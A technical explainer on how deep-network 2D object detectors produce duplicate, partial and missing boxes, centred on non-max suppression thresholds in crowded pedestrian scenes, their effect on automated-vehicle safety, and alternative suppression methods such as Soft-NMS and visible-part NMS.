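# Failure modes of deep-network 2D object detectors: non-max suppression, duplicate and partial boxes, and their effect on safety

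## How a detector turns an image into boxes

A 2D object detector finds objects of known kinds, such as people, cars or traffic signs, in a camera image and draws an upright rectangle, called a box, around each one. Almost all current detectors are deep neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from training on example images rather than from hand-written rules. Photo search, video surveillance and automated vehicles all use detectors. An automated vehicle may steer and brake based on the boxes, so a wrong or missing box can contribute to a collision.

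Suppose an automated car approaches a crossing with five pedestrians. A couple is crossing side by side, so close together that one partly covers the other in the image. The network finds both, but the step that removes duplicates deletes the second box because it overlaps the first so much. A jogger at the kerb gets two boxes, one around her whole body and one around her head and trunk. A courier is walking towards the car's lane, but his box is too far back, so his leading arm and leg are outside it. A child half hidden behind a parked van gets no box.

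The car therefore receives four boxes for five people. The jogger's second box is a duplicate, and the courier's box is partial. The neighbour and the child both count as misses, which are real objects that no output box matches. The network detected the neighbour, but that box was deleted, and it never detected the child.

### From image to output

The network first passes layers of small filters over the pixels to produce a coarser grid. Each cell in the grid holds a list of numbers, called features, that describe the patch of image around it. *What Makes for End-to-End Object Detection?* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the next steps, which are much the same in most detectors. Each position in the grid, or each of several preset rectangles at that position, is a candidate. For every candidate, one part of the network computes a score for each class of object and another computes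 where the four sides of the box should lie.

There are always far more candidate boxes than objects, so that no object goes without one. The detector in *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) places nine preset rectangles ("anchors") at each of about 2,400 positions in a typical grid, which makes some 21,600 candidates. YOLO26, a detector family that its vendor describes in *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), has 8,400 candidates in one of its two output branches.

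Two filters then cut the thousands of boxes down to a handful. The first drops every box whose confidence score, a number from 0 to 1, falls below a chosen threshold. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a set of lecture notes largely written by an AI model, gives an example in which Faster R-CNN, with a threshold of 0.7, correctly finds two cats and two remote controls in a photograph. A lower threshold also lets through a "couch" and a "bed", each covering most of the picture with a score of about 0.54. The second filter, non-max suppression (NMS), keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes others of the same class that overlap it too much.

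Detectors differ mainly in how they produce candidate boxes. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions likely to contain an object of any class, then classify each region and adjust its box. In 2015, Faster R-CNN processed five images per second on a graphics processor, with 300 proposals per image.

One-stage detectors such as SSD, RetinaNet and the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") series skip the proposals and predict classes and boxes for the whole grid in one pass. The early ones adjust preset rectangles. Later ones, such as FCOS and YOLOv8, predict each box from a grid point, without a preset rectangle.

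Transformer detectors began with DETR in 2020. They replace the grid of candidates with a fixed number of learned slots, called object queries, and each query outputs either one box or "no object". Training matches each real object to exactly one query, so these detectors can work without NMS. The first versions were slow, but successors such as RT-DETR run in real time.

Some detectors now combine methods from these families. YOLO26 is a one-stage detector, but its default branch uses the one-to-one pairing and outputs at most 300 boxes without NMS. Its other branch needs NMS but is typically slightly more accurate, according to Jocher and colleagues.

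### Measuring overlap

Training, NMS and evaluation all use intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. IoU is 0 for boxes that do not overlap and 1 for identical ones.

Suppose the courier's ground-truth box, drawn by a human for checking, is 60 pixels wide and 160 high, an area of 9,600 pixels. The detector's box is the same size but lies 15 pixels too far back. The two boxes share a strip 45 pixels wide, which is 45 × 160 = 7,200 pixels. Together they cover 9,600 + 9,600 − 7,200 = 12,000 pixels. The IoU is 7,200 / 12,000 = 0.60, and a quarter of the courier's width lies outside the detector's box.

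The same calculation explains what happened to the couple. If their boxes are also 60 by 160 pixels and are offset horizontally by 15 pixels, the IoU is again 0.60, even though the boxes belong to two people. NMS with a suppression threshold of 0.5 deletes one of the boxes, because IoU measures only how much they overlap, not whether they show the same person.

### Why one pedestrian gets several boxes

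During training, software compares the candidates with the ground-truth boxes and labels some candidates positive, meaning that the detector should report an object there. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, a number that falls when positive candidates get higher scores and negative candidates get lower ones. The loss also measures errors in the positions of the box's sides, but only for positive candidates.

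Most detectors allow several of these positives per object. In Faster R-CNN, an anchor is positive if its IoU with a ground-truth box exceeds 0.7 or is the highest of any anchor for that box, so one object can make several anchors positive. An anchor is negative if its IoU with every ground-truth box is below 0.3, and the remaining anchors are not used in training. The NMS branch of YOLO26 assigns up to ten candidates to each object.

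If training rewards a network for giving ten high scores to one courier, the network will give several high scores to the next courier too. *Group DETR* (2022) attributes duplicates to this kind of training, which teaches the network to output several predictions per object and does nothing to promote one of them and demote the rest. In *End-to-End Object Detection with Fully Convolutional Network* (2020), removing NMS from FCOS lowered its mean average precision, the field's usual accuracy score out of 100, by 28.4 points. *One-to-Few Label Assignment for End-to-End Dense Detection* (2023) shows severe duplication for the same detector without NMS in sample images from CrowdHuman, a collection of crowded scenes.

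Rewarding only one candidate per object during training is not enough to eliminate duplicate boxes. Sun and colleagues retrained RetinaNet, CenterNet and FCOS with a single positive per object, chosen by position alone. NMS still added 3.2, 8.6 and 2.8 points of average precision respectively on COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, which indicates that duplicates remained.

They explain that the best-placed candidate tended to have only a middling score. Training therefore pushed down the neighbours that already scored high, leaving all the scores low and so close together that no threshold could separate the best candidate from its duplicates. When they chose the positive by its classification score as well as its position, a clear gap opened between the best and second-best scores, and the effect of NMS shrank to between −0.1 and +0.2 points.

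In the reverse test, DETR's score fell from 40.0 points to 12.6 when it was trained without the classification part of the choice, and adding NMS raised it only to 23.6. These detectors date from 2017 to 2020, but the finding is relevant to newer ones. The term "one-to-one" on a data sheet does not by itself establish that duplicates are gone, because that also depends on how training picks the one prediction for each object.

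Developers keep the generous assignment because more positives give the network more to learn from, especially early in training. YOLO26 therefore trains both branches together and gradually shifts the weight towards the one-to-one branch.

Very small objects can have the opposite problem. Many YOLO detectors accept a candidate as positive only if its centre lies inside the ground-truth box, and a distant pedestrian's box may be too small to contain any candidate's centre. Jocher and colleagues point out that such a pedestrian contributes nothing to training. To prevent this, they enlarge tiny boxes, but only for selecting candidates.

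### Counting hits and misses

Evaluators take a detector's boxes in order from highest score to lowest and try to match each to a ground-truth box of the same class. A match usually requires an IoU of at least 0.5, and each ground-truth box can match only once. A matched box is a true positive. An unmatched box is a false positive, whether it is a duplicate, a badly placed box or a ghost detection with no such object nearby. A ground-truth box with no match is a false negative, or miss.

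With plausible numbers, the four boxes at the crossing come out like this:

| Box | Confidence score | IoU with that person's ground-truth box | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining member of the couple | 0.95 | 0.85 | True positive |
| Jogger, whole body | 0.92 | 0.88 | True positive |
| Courier, partial box | 0.80 | 0.60 | True positive |
| Jogger, head and trunk | 0.65 | 0.55 | False positive |

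Precision is the share of boxes that are correct, here 3 of 4, or 0.75. Recall is the share of real objects found, here 3 of 5, or 0.60. The partial box counts as fully correct. The jogger's second box counts as incorrect, despite an IoU above 0.5, because the first box is already matched to her.

Precision and recall both depend on the confidence threshold. At a threshold of 0.85, only the two highest-scoring boxes remain, so precision rises to 1, recall falls to 0.40, and the courier becomes the third missed object. Average precision does not depend on any one threshold. Evaluators lower the threshold step by step, plot precision against recall, and take the area under the curve. In the crossing example, precision stays at 1 until recall reaches its maximum of 0.60, so the average precision is 0.60. The duplicate ranks last, so it does not lower the average precision.

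Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of average precision over all classes. COCO also averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which rewards tight boxes. The vendor of YOLO26 measured 40.9 to 57.5 points on COCO for the model's five sizes. Because mAP averages pedestrians with classes such as giraffes and toasters, it gives little information about how well a detector finds any one of them.

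Pedestrian benchmarks therefore often use the log-average miss rate. The miss rate is 1 minus recall. Evaluators read it off at nine rates of false boxes per image, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 (one false box in a hundred images) to 1 (one in every image). They then average the logarithms of the nine miss rates and convert the result back:

log-average miss rate = exp( (ln m₁ + ln m₂ + … + ln m₉) / 9 )

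Here m₁ to m₉ are the nine miss rates, and lower is better. For a camera that takes 30 images a second, even the strictest of the nine points allows about one false box every three seconds. Unlike a vehicle, however, the benchmark treats each image separately.

### From boxes to braking

In a vehicle, a tracker usually links the boxes from one image to the next to maintain each object's identity and estimate its speed. Sensor fusion combines the camera's results with those of other sensors, such as radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path, uses the combined results.

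A planner needs distances in metres, but a box is measured in pixels. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the conversion for a braking controller. Software uses the box, the camera's calibration and earlier images to estimate how far away the object is, how far it extends sideways and how long the car has until a collision. It then calculates how much braking each object requires, and the largest value determines whether the car keeps its speed, slows down or brakes hard. An error in the box can therefore cause an error in the object's estimated position. For example, if the software assumes that the lower edge of the box is where a pedestrian's feet meet the road, a box that ends at the knees makes the estimated distance too large.

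Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) point out in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* that a vehicle may treat the area outside a box as free space it can drive through. The courier's arm and leg are in that area. They argue that if a planner keeps no extra distance from the boxes, safety depends on whether the box contains the whole person. A box with an IoU above 0.5 can then be dangerous, while a far too large one with an IoU below 0.5 is safe. Real planners usually do keep a margin, and Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022), in *Unaligned but Safe*, rely on it as a fixed buffer that can absorb part of the error. Whether the courier's missing 15 pixels matter therefore depends on how wide the buffer is and how much road 15 pixels represent at his distance.

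The vocabulary for such cases comes from *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020), where HAD stands for highly automated driving. A weakness, which the paper calls an "insufficiency", is a lasting trait of the network, such as poor performance on scenes unlike its training images. It stays hidden until a particular input triggers it and causes an error, a measurable fault in the output: a false positive, a miss, a wrong size or position, an unreliable confidence score, or an answer that arrives too late. A failure is a malfunction of the whole vehicle, such as unnecessary braking.

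In the example of the child behind the van, the network might have learned to recognise pedestrians mainly by their legs, which is a weakness. The van hides the child's legs, so the detector outputs no box for the child, which is an error. The error does not lead to a failure if the lidar detects the child or the car turns off before reaching the van. If the child steps out and the car does not brake, the vehicle has failed.

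The deleted neighbour fits the scheme less neatly, because the network produced a box for it and a setting in the post-processing software then removed that box. Sämann and colleagues list post-processing among the development choices that make a network's weaknesses worse, but an assessor who examines only the network will not find the cause of that miss.

The same error can cause a failure in one situation and not in another. In the braking controller of Pham Cong and colleagues, missing an object changes the car's action only if the object is within a certain stretch of road. That stretch depends on the car's speed, its path and how hard it is already braking. Once the car is braking as hard as it can, the stretch shrinks to zero, so missing another pedestrian doesn't change what the controller does.

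## Setting the threshold in non-max suppression

The two boxes around the couple at the crossing had an IoU of 0.60, so NMS with a suppression threshold of 0.5 deleted one of them. Engineers usually set this threshold once, and the detector uses the same value on empty roads and at crowded crossings. A threshold above 0.60 would have kept both boxes, but it would also have let through more duplicates.

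### The algorithm

The usual form of NMS is greedy, meaning that it takes the best remaining box at each step and never revisits the choice. It rests on the assumption that strongly overlapping boxes show the same object, which Hosang, Benenson and Schiele (2017), in *Learning non-maximum suppression*, trace back to at least 1994. The software runs these steps separately for each class:

1. Drop every box whose score is below the confidence threshold, and sort the rest from highest score to lowest.
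2. Move the highest-scoring box from the list to the output.
3. Calculate the IoU between that box and every box still on the list, and delete those whose IoU exceeds the suppression threshold.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty.

For example, a detector might produce five boxes for two pedestrians. The boxes are all 40 pixels wide, equally tall and level with each other. Boxes A and B fit their pedestrians exactly.

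| Box | Pedestrian | Left edge (pixels) | Score | IoU with A | IoU with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Left | 100 | 0.95 | – | 0.25 |
| B | Right | 124 | 0.90 | 0.25 | – |
| C | Left | 104 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| D | Right | 120 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| E | Left | 94 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.14 |

With a suppression threshold of 0.5, the first round outputs A and deletes C and E. The second round outputs B and deletes D. The list is now empty, and each pedestrian has one box.

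Now suppose the right pedestrian stands 12 pixels closer to the left one, so that B starts at pixel 112 and D at 108. Their IoUs with A rise to 0.54 and 0.67. The first round outputs A and deletes every other box, leaving the right pedestrian without one. B had the highest score of any box on that pedestrian, but the algorithm never checks for this. Hosang, Benenson and Schiele (2015) therefore point out in *A convnet for non-maximum suppression* that greedy NMS is not strictly non-maximum suppression, because it removes overlapping boxes whether or not they are local maxima.

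### How close is too close

A short formula gives the distance at which deletion starts. Take two boxes of width w and height h, one shifted sideways by d pixels. They share an area of (w − d)h. Together they cover 2wh − (w − d)h = (w + d)h. The height cancels out:

IoU = (w − d) / (w + d)

NMS deletes the lower-scoring box if this exceeds the threshold t. Solving for d gives the condition

d < w(1 − t) / (1 + t)

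At t = 0.5 the right-hand side is w/3, at 0.6 it is w/4, and at 0.7 it is about w/6.

*CityPersons* (Zhang, Benenson and Schiele, 2017) reports that most pedestrians in Caltech, an older dataset of images taken from a car, are about 80 pixels high and 40 wide. When two boxes of this size are side by side at the same height, non-max suppression deletes one if their horizontal offset is less than 13.3 pixels at a threshold of 0.5, or less than 10 pixels at 0.6. At an offset of 12 pixels, their IoU is 28/52 = 0.54, so a threshold of 0.5 deletes one box and 0.6 keeps both. The two limits differ by only 3.3 pixels, so a small error in a box's position can determine whether a pedestrian stays in the output.

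Raising the threshold to 0.6, however, also lets some duplicates through. If a lone pedestrian has a second box shifted by 12 pixels, that pair also has an IoU of 0.54, and both boxes survive. NMS receives the same coordinates in both cases, and possibly the same scores, so no threshold can keep both boxes for two pedestrians and also remove the duplicate for one.

The same conflict arises within a single image at the crossing. The jogger's whole-body and head-and-trunk boxes have IoUs of 0.88 and 0.55 with her ground-truth box. If the ground-truth box lies inside the first box and contains the second, the IoU between the two is 0.88 × 0.55 ≈ 0.48. The threshold must be below 0.48 to remove her duplicate, but at least 0.60 to keep both people in the couple.

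The CityPersons annotators marked the top of the head and the midpoint between the feet, and software drew a box 0.41 times as wide as it was high. A person 1.70 metres tall therefore gets a box about 70 centimetres wide, and the limit, a third of that width, is about 23 centimetres. The centres of two adults standing shoulder to shoulder and facing the camera are further apart than that. At a threshold of 0.5, the people at risk are therefore mainly those who stand partly behind someone else from the camera's viewpoint, like a couple crossing the road abreast.

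The formula assumes boxes of equal size. When a smaller box lies entirely inside a larger one, the IoU is the smaller area divided by the larger. Suppose a child stands in front of an adult, and the child's box lies inside the adult's and has the same proportions but 60% of the height. The IoU is then 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. A threshold of 0.5 or 0.4 keeps both boxes, but a threshold of 0.3 deletes the one with the lower score.

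### What can go wrong

The most obvious failure is that NMS deletes a neighbouring person's box. This can happen even when the two people are far enough apart for accurate boxes to both survive, because boxes in a crowd are often slightly out of place. *Repulsion Loss* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2017) describes how one pedestrian's box drifts towards a similar-looking, overlapping pedestrian, and NMS then deletes it. Two 40-pixel-wide boxes offset horizontally by 14 pixels have an IoU of 0.48, so both should survive at a threshold of 0.5. If one drifts 2 pixels towards the other, the IoU rises to 0.54 and NMS deletes one of them.

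NMS sometimes deletes an accurate box and keeps a worse one for the same object. Suppose the detector in the 12-pixel example had also produced a box starting at pixel 116, 4 pixels too far to the right. Its IoU with A is only 0.43, so NMS with a threshold of 0.5 keeps it but deletes the exact box B. The remaining box leaves out the leftmost 4 pixels of the pedestrian on the right, but the usual evaluation still counts it as correct.

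NMS fails to remove duplicates that differ enough from the box it keeps. A box as wide as a pedestrian but covering only the top 45% of the body has an IoU of 0.45 with the whole-body box, so NMS with a threshold of 0.5 does not remove it. In sample images from Hosang and colleagues, the false boxes left by greedy NMS were mostly boxes on parts of people or overly large boxes containing a person.

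A badly placed box can also delete a good one, because NMS orders boxes only by confidence score. If two pedestrians are 12 pixels apart, a box midway between them is 6 pixels from each and has an IoU of 0.74 with both correct boxes. If it has the highest score, NMS deletes both correct boxes at any threshold up to 0.7. The remaining box leaves out 6 pixels of each pedestrian, and the evaluation counts one pedestrian as detected and the other as missed.

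Wang and colleagues found that about 20% of all false positives on CityPersons overlapped at least two pedestrians with an IoU of 0.1 or more. Many of these boxes lay between two people or enclosed both, and their scores were relatively high.

The mismatch arises partly because training usually scores class and position with separate losses. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2025) found in *Dense Object Detection Based on De-homogenized Queries* that the mismatch also affects transformer detectors, which can discard well-placed candidates because their confidence is low. *Attribute-aware Pedestrian Detection in a Crowd* (2019) notes that some detectors learn an additional placement score to guide NMS. Error analysis can measure how often NMS keeps a badly placed box and removes a better one.

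The remaining failure arises because NMS runs separately for each class. A person on a bicycle can end up with one box labeled pedestrian and another labeled cyclist, even if the two boxes are identical. No suppression threshold prevents this. Running NMS across all classes would remove the duplicate, but then a bicycle's box could suppress the box of a pedestrian standing in front of it.

Giving one object two class labels barely affects average precision, because evaluators calculate it separately for each class. Upganlawar (2026), in *Coordinate Frame Recovery, Per Class NMS and Null Return Modelling*, took advantage of this in a lidar detection contest. The detector kept labelling trucks as vehicles, so the entry also listed vehicle detections as trucks, ranked below the existing truck detections. The truck score rose and the vehicle score didn't change. A planner that received both lists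 would get some objects twice.

### How often pedestrians overlap this much

How often non-max suppression deletes a neighbour depends on where the camera is. *CrowdHuman* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) counts the pairs of people whose ground-truth boxes overlap by more than a given IoU. The table gives the average number of pairs per image, next to the distance limit from the formula.

| IoU above | Limit for 40-pixel boxes | Caltech | CityPersons | CrowdHuman |
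|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21.5 pixels | 0.06 | 0.96 | 9.02 |
| 0.4 | 17.1 pixels | 0.03 | 0.58 | 4.89 |
| 0.5 | 13.3 pixels | 0.02 | 0.32 | 2.40 |
| 0.6 | 10.0 pixels | 0.01 | 0.17 | 1.01 |
| 0.7 | 7.1 pixels | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 4.4 pixels | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The problem is more common in CrowdHuman than it would be for a car, because the dataset's makers collected pictures from web searches, including parties and sports, and discarded those with few people or little overlap. CityPersons is closer to real driving because its images were recorded on drives through city centres in Germany and neighbouring countries. Even in CityPersons, a threshold of 0.5 puts about one pair of people at risk in every three images. Caltech has on average only one person in every three images, so testing a detector on it would hardly ever reveal the fault.

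Counting people instead of pairs gives a similar result. Chu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Detection in Crowded Scenes*, found that 20,816 of the 99,481 people in CrowdHuman's validation images (21%) overlap someone else with an IoU above 0.5. In CityPersons, 108 of 1,579 people (7%) do. Lower thresholds affect far more people. Wang and colleagues report that 26% of a larger group of 3,157 CityPersons pedestrians have an overlap above 0.3.

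The 7% is probably too low. The 1,579 people come from the benchmark's standard "reasonable" subset, which excludes anyone more than 35% hidden. When two equal boxes shifted sideways have an IoU above 0.5, the front box covers more than two thirds of the rear box. The person behind is then often too hidden to be included, so the subset leaves out many of the people whose boxes NMS is most likely to delete.

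Chu and colleagues also measured how many of these people a two-stage detector found with the NMS threshold at 0.5. On CityPersons, the detector found 64 of the 108 strongly overlapping pedestrians (59%), compared with 93% of the others. On CrowdHuman, the figures were 65% and 85%. These gaps are not due to NMS alone, because people who are partly hidden are also harder for the network to recognise.

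In *NMS by Representative Region*, Huang, Ge and colleagues (2020) measured how many people are lost to NMS alone. They gave NMS one perfectly placed box for each of the 99,481 people in CrowdHuman, all with a score of 1. At a threshold of 0.5, 90,232 boxes remained, a loss of 9%. At 0.7, the loss was about 1%.

An assessor can repeat this test on any labelled set of images without running the detector. The test measures the loss that the threshold would cause if every box were perfect. In crowds, the detector's boxes shift towards each other, so the real loss may be higher.

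### Choosing between a high and a low threshold

Hosang and colleagues state that, for greedy NMS to work well, suppression must be wide enough to delete every high-scoring duplicate but narrow enough to keep a high-scoring box on the nearest other object. A low threshold easily meets both conditions when objects are far apart. In crowds the conditions conflict, so any fixed threshold reduces either recall or precision.

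They demonstrated this on PETS, a set of crowded video sequences. With a threshold of 0, a box deletes every other box that touches it, which gave high precision but a low maximum recall. Raising the threshold increased both the maximum recall and the number of high-scoring false boxes.

Results on CrowdHuman show how large the effect can be. Chu and colleagues ran the same two-stage detector with six thresholds:

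| Suppression threshold | Average precision (higher is better) | Log-average miss rate (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 72.3 | 48.5 |
| 0.4 | 80.7 | 44.6 |
| 0.5 | 85.8 | 42.9 |
| 0.6 | 88.1 | 45.4 |
| 0.7 | 87.1 | 56.5 |
| 0.8 | 82.8 | 68.5 |

Average precision is best at a non-max suppression threshold of 0.6, and the log-average miss rate is best at 0.5. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 improves average precision by 1.3 points but worsens the miss rate by 13.6 points. A duplicate that ranks low, like the jogger's second box, barely lowers average precision. The log-average miss rate allows at most one false box per image, and a few confident duplicates on a crowded image reach that limit. To stay within it, the evaluator must raise the confidence threshold, which also removes correct boxes.

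Setting the threshold too low mainly lowers average precision, while setting it too high mainly worsens the miss rate. If a report gives only average precision, a threshold of 0.7 can look as good as 0.5. Huang and colleagues estimated that, at 0.7, a well-trained Faster R-CNN left about 50,000 redundant or false boxes with confidence scores above 0.5 on CrowdHuman's validation images.

Individual errors give more direct evidence. If the NMS threshold is too low, the detector will miss some people however far the evaluator lowers the confidence threshold. *Repulsion Loss* reports a hint of this on CityPersons. When the number of false positives allowed rose from 100 to 500, the share of missed hidden pedestrians who were hidden by other people rose from 61% to 69%, so lowering the confidence threshold recovered a smaller proportion of them than of the people behind cars or posts. These figures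 do not show whether NMS deleted the missed people's boxes or the network never produced any. To find out, an assessor has to save the boxes from before NMS and look for one that matches the missed person.

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a study of pedestrian detectors, includes tests with a confidence threshold of 0. This setting is useful to examine because low scores can't explain a miss. A suppression threshold that is too high typically produces a cluster of false positives around people the detector has already found.

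The evaluation rule needs checking too. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) defines a box as a false positive if it overlaps a pedestrian with an IoU above 0.5 and another box fits that pedestrian better. Taken literally, this definition also covers the correct box on a neighbouring pedestrian 12 pixels away. If a detector keeps both boxes, the neighbour's box would count as both a correct detection and a false positive.

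For a car, the main argument for a high threshold is that a tracker may be able to merge two boxes on one person, but later software never receives a pedestrian's box that suppression has deleted. The argument for a low threshold is that it removes more duplicates, each of which might otherwise look like another person in the road, and seldom deletes a real pedestrian's box, because most road scenes contain few overlapping pedestrians.

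A threshold that works on one dataset may not suit another. For people in COCO, Hosang and colleagues found that the best threshold was 0.5 for those with little occlusion and 0.4 for those with heavy occlusion, although crowding would suggest a higher threshold for the second group. This is probably because COCO's boxes cover only the visible part of a person, so the boxes of two people rarely overlap much. Huang and colleagues show a pair of people whose full-body boxes have an IoU of 0.63, while the boxes around their visible parts have an IoU of only 0.18. A threshold tuned on COCO is therefore a poor guide for a detector that draws full-body boxes, such as one trained on CityPersons.

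Setting a separate threshold for each class removes part of the conflict, since pedestrians walk in groups. Upganlawar used 0.7 for pedestrians and 0.3 for vehicles and trucks. Lowering the pedestrian threshold to 0.3 deleted 2,039 of 11,522 pedestrian boxes but reduced average precision by only 0.3 points, so most of the deleted boxes were probably wrong or ranked low. These were lidar boxes, and the effect may be larger or smaller for camera images.

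The NMS threshold matters much less for detectors that already output few duplicates. *Order Matters* (2026) added NMS to recent query-based detectors on CrowdHuman. A threshold of 0.7 deleted some correct boxes and lowered average precision by 0.1 to 0.3 points, while 0.8 or 0.9 typically raised it by 0.1 to 0.2 points. For detectors that depend on NMS, a separate threshold for pedestrians still has to work for both a lone jogger and a couple walking side by side, so researchers have looked for ways to replace the fixed threshold.

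## Choosing another way to remove duplicate boxes

NMS with one fixed suppression threshold cannot both keep both boxes for the couple at the crossing and remove the jogger's second box. Engineers can change the suppression rule, replace it with a small trained network, or train the detector to output only one box per object.

Two boxes from the crossing are useful for comparing the options. A good method keeps the neighbour's box, which NMS deleted. That box has an IoU of 0.60 with the box NMS kept, and suppose its confidence score was 0.90. A good method also removes the jogger's head-and-trunk box, which has a score of 0.65 and an IoU of about 0.48 with her whole-body box.

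### Lowering scores instead of deleting boxes

Bodla, Singh and colleagues (2017), in *Soft-NMS*, changed one line of the greedy algorithm. When a box overlaps a higher-scoring one, the software lowers its score instead of deleting it. They tested two formulas, where s is the old score and t a threshold:

Linear: new score = s × (1 − IoU) if IoU ≥ t, otherwise s

Gaussian: new score = s × exp(−IoU² / σ)

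They set t to 0.3 and σ to 0.5. The linear formula abruptly cuts a box's score by 30% at the threshold, while the Gaussian formula lowers scores smoothly. Both apply again in every round, so a box that overlaps several higher-scoring boxes loses score several times. In one street scene, this suppressed a wide box that spanned several people.

The two boxes from the crossing come out like this:

| Box | Old score | IoU with the better box | Linear | Gaussian |
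|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour in the couple | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Jogger, head and trunk | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.41 |

Both the neighbour's box and the duplicate remain, and under the Gaussian formula only a confidence threshold between 0.41 and 0.44 would separate them. Which box scores higher also depends on their original scores. If the neighbour's box had started at 0.70, which is plausible for someone partly hidden, its new score would be 0.34, below the duplicate's. A vehicle that ignores boxes scoring under 0.5 would miss the neighbour in either case.

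With Soft-NMS, the confidence threshold rather than the suppression threshold therefore determines which boxes are kept. This tends to raise average precision, because the metric counts correct boxes however low they rank. In their 2025 study of dense detection, Huang and colleagues list an average precision of 88.2 on CrowdHuman for a two-stage detector with Soft-NMS. *Density-based Object Detection in Crowded Scenes* (Zhao, Wan and Chan, 2025) lists 85.8 for the same type of detector with standard NMS. The log-average miss rate is 42.9 with both.

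The Jaccard index is also the same with both methods, at 79.8. It measures how well the final set of boxes agrees with the set of real people at the best single confidence threshold, so it better reflects what a planner receives.

Soft-NMS requires no retraining and takes about as much computation as standard NMS. On COCO, it raised the average precision of Faster R-CNN from 24.4 to 25.5. With R-FCN, another two-stage detector, the largest gains were 3 to 6 points, for animals that stand in herds, such as zebras and sheep.

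### Thresholds that follow the crowd

Adaptive NMS (2019) raises the suppression threshold only where people stand close together. The detector gets an extra output that predicts a density for each box, defined as the highest IoU between that person's box and anyone else's. *Attribute-aware Pedestrian Detection in a Crowd* gives the rule for the highest-scoring box in each round:

threshold = max(t, density)

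With t = 0.45, the jogger's threshold stays at 0.45 because nobody is near her, and her duplicate disappears. For the couple, the threshold rises to 0.60, which leaves no margin for error. Their boxes are 60 pixels wide and 15 pixels apart. If the detector draws them one pixel closer together, their IoU is 0.62 and one of them disappears. Huang and colleagues show a case of this kind in their 2020 paper on visible body parts.

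The higher threshold also applies to every box around the couple, including their duplicates. A density value measures how crowded a place is but doesn't identify which box belongs to the neighbour. *NOH-NMS* (2020) attributes the false positives of Adaptive NMS to this missing information.

On CrowdHuman, Adaptive NMS lowered average precision from 84.9 to 84.7 and worsened the log-average miss rate from 46.3 to 47.7. *FeatureNMS* (2020) tested the method with ground-truth densities, which no real detector has. Precision was still slightly below that of standard NMS at nearly every level of recall, because the raised thresholds let through more false boxes in dense areas. Both results come from researchers who were proposing a rival method, but bad density predictions, the most obvious excuse, can't explain the second result.

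A newer version, from 2025, does better. Zhao and colleagues train the detector to spread one unit of density per person over the grid positions that predict that person best. Each box then gets its own threshold:

threshold = 0.5 + 0.3 × f(density)

The function f rescales the densities in an image to between 0 and 1, so thresholds lie between 0.5 and 0.8. After each round, the software reduces the density of the remaining boxes that overlap the one it just kept, because there is one fewer person left to find there.

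On CrowdHuman, this rule raised average precision by 0.3 to 1.2 points across four detectors and the Jaccard index by 0.4 to 2.1 points. The log-average miss rate changed by between −0.4 and +0.2 points. However, there is still a trade-off between average precision and miss rate. When Zhao and colleagues chose a version of f with higher thresholds, average precision rose to 90.2 but the miss rate worsened to 44.7. A version with lower thresholds produced 89.0 and 44.0.

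The rescaling could leave duplicate boxes on an ordinary road, because it gives the densest spot in every image a threshold of 0.8. Even if the image shows a single jogger, many of her duplicates would survive the first round at that threshold. Zhao and colleagues improved all three detectors they tried on CityPersons, but they changed both the training and the suppression rule in those tests, so the results don't isolate the effect of the rule.

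### Comparing only the visible parts

The visible parts of two people who overlap in an image rarely cover the same area. The 2020 method of Huang and colleagues therefore predicts two boxes for each person, one around the whole body and one around the visible part. It outputs the whole-body boxes but uses the visible-part boxes to calculate the IoU for suppression.

In the couple, the person in front is fully visible in a box 60 pixels wide, and the person behind is visible only as a strip 15 pixels wide beside it. Their visible boxes don't overlap, so the IoU is 0, compared with 0.60 for their whole-body boxes. Two boxes on the same person usually overlap strongly, whether they cover the visible part or the whole body, so a fairly low threshold on visible-box IoU can remove duplicates without deleting the person behind.

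With standard NMS, the two-box detector found 88.6% of the people in CrowdHuman. Applying NMS to the visible boxes instead raised this to 93.3%. It also raised average precision from 85.6 to 89.3 and lowered the log-average miss rate from 44.2 to 43.4, whereas Soft-NMS did not improve both of these scores.

Comparing boxes around the visible parts of people requires training images in which annotators have marked those parts, which CityPersons and CrowdHuman provide. The method can still fail when a child stands directly in front of an adult. The adult's visible parts surround the child, so the rectangle around them still contains the child's box. The IoU stays at 0.36, the same as for the whole bodies, and suppression with a low threshold can delete one of the boxes.

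The other weakness is that duplicates survive more easily on people who are mostly hidden. If the visible strip of a person is 15 pixels wide, two predictions of it need to be shifted sideways by only 5 pixels for their IoU to fall to 0.5.

### Two predictions from one candidate

Two candidate boxes that cover the same two people contain almost the same pixels and so have almost the same features. Standard training nevertheless requires one candidate to predict the left person and the other to predict the right. Chu and colleagues address this problem with CrowdDet, a detector in which each candidate predicts both people.

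Each candidate has two output slots, both with a score and a box. In training, the software tries both ways of pairing the slots with the people that the candidate overlaps, and uses the pairing with the smaller loss. If there is only one person, the other slot learns to report background. Because each slot is matched to a different person, two boxes from one candidate should never be duplicates. The suppression step, Set NMS, therefore adds a test that stops a box from deleting another box from the same candidate.

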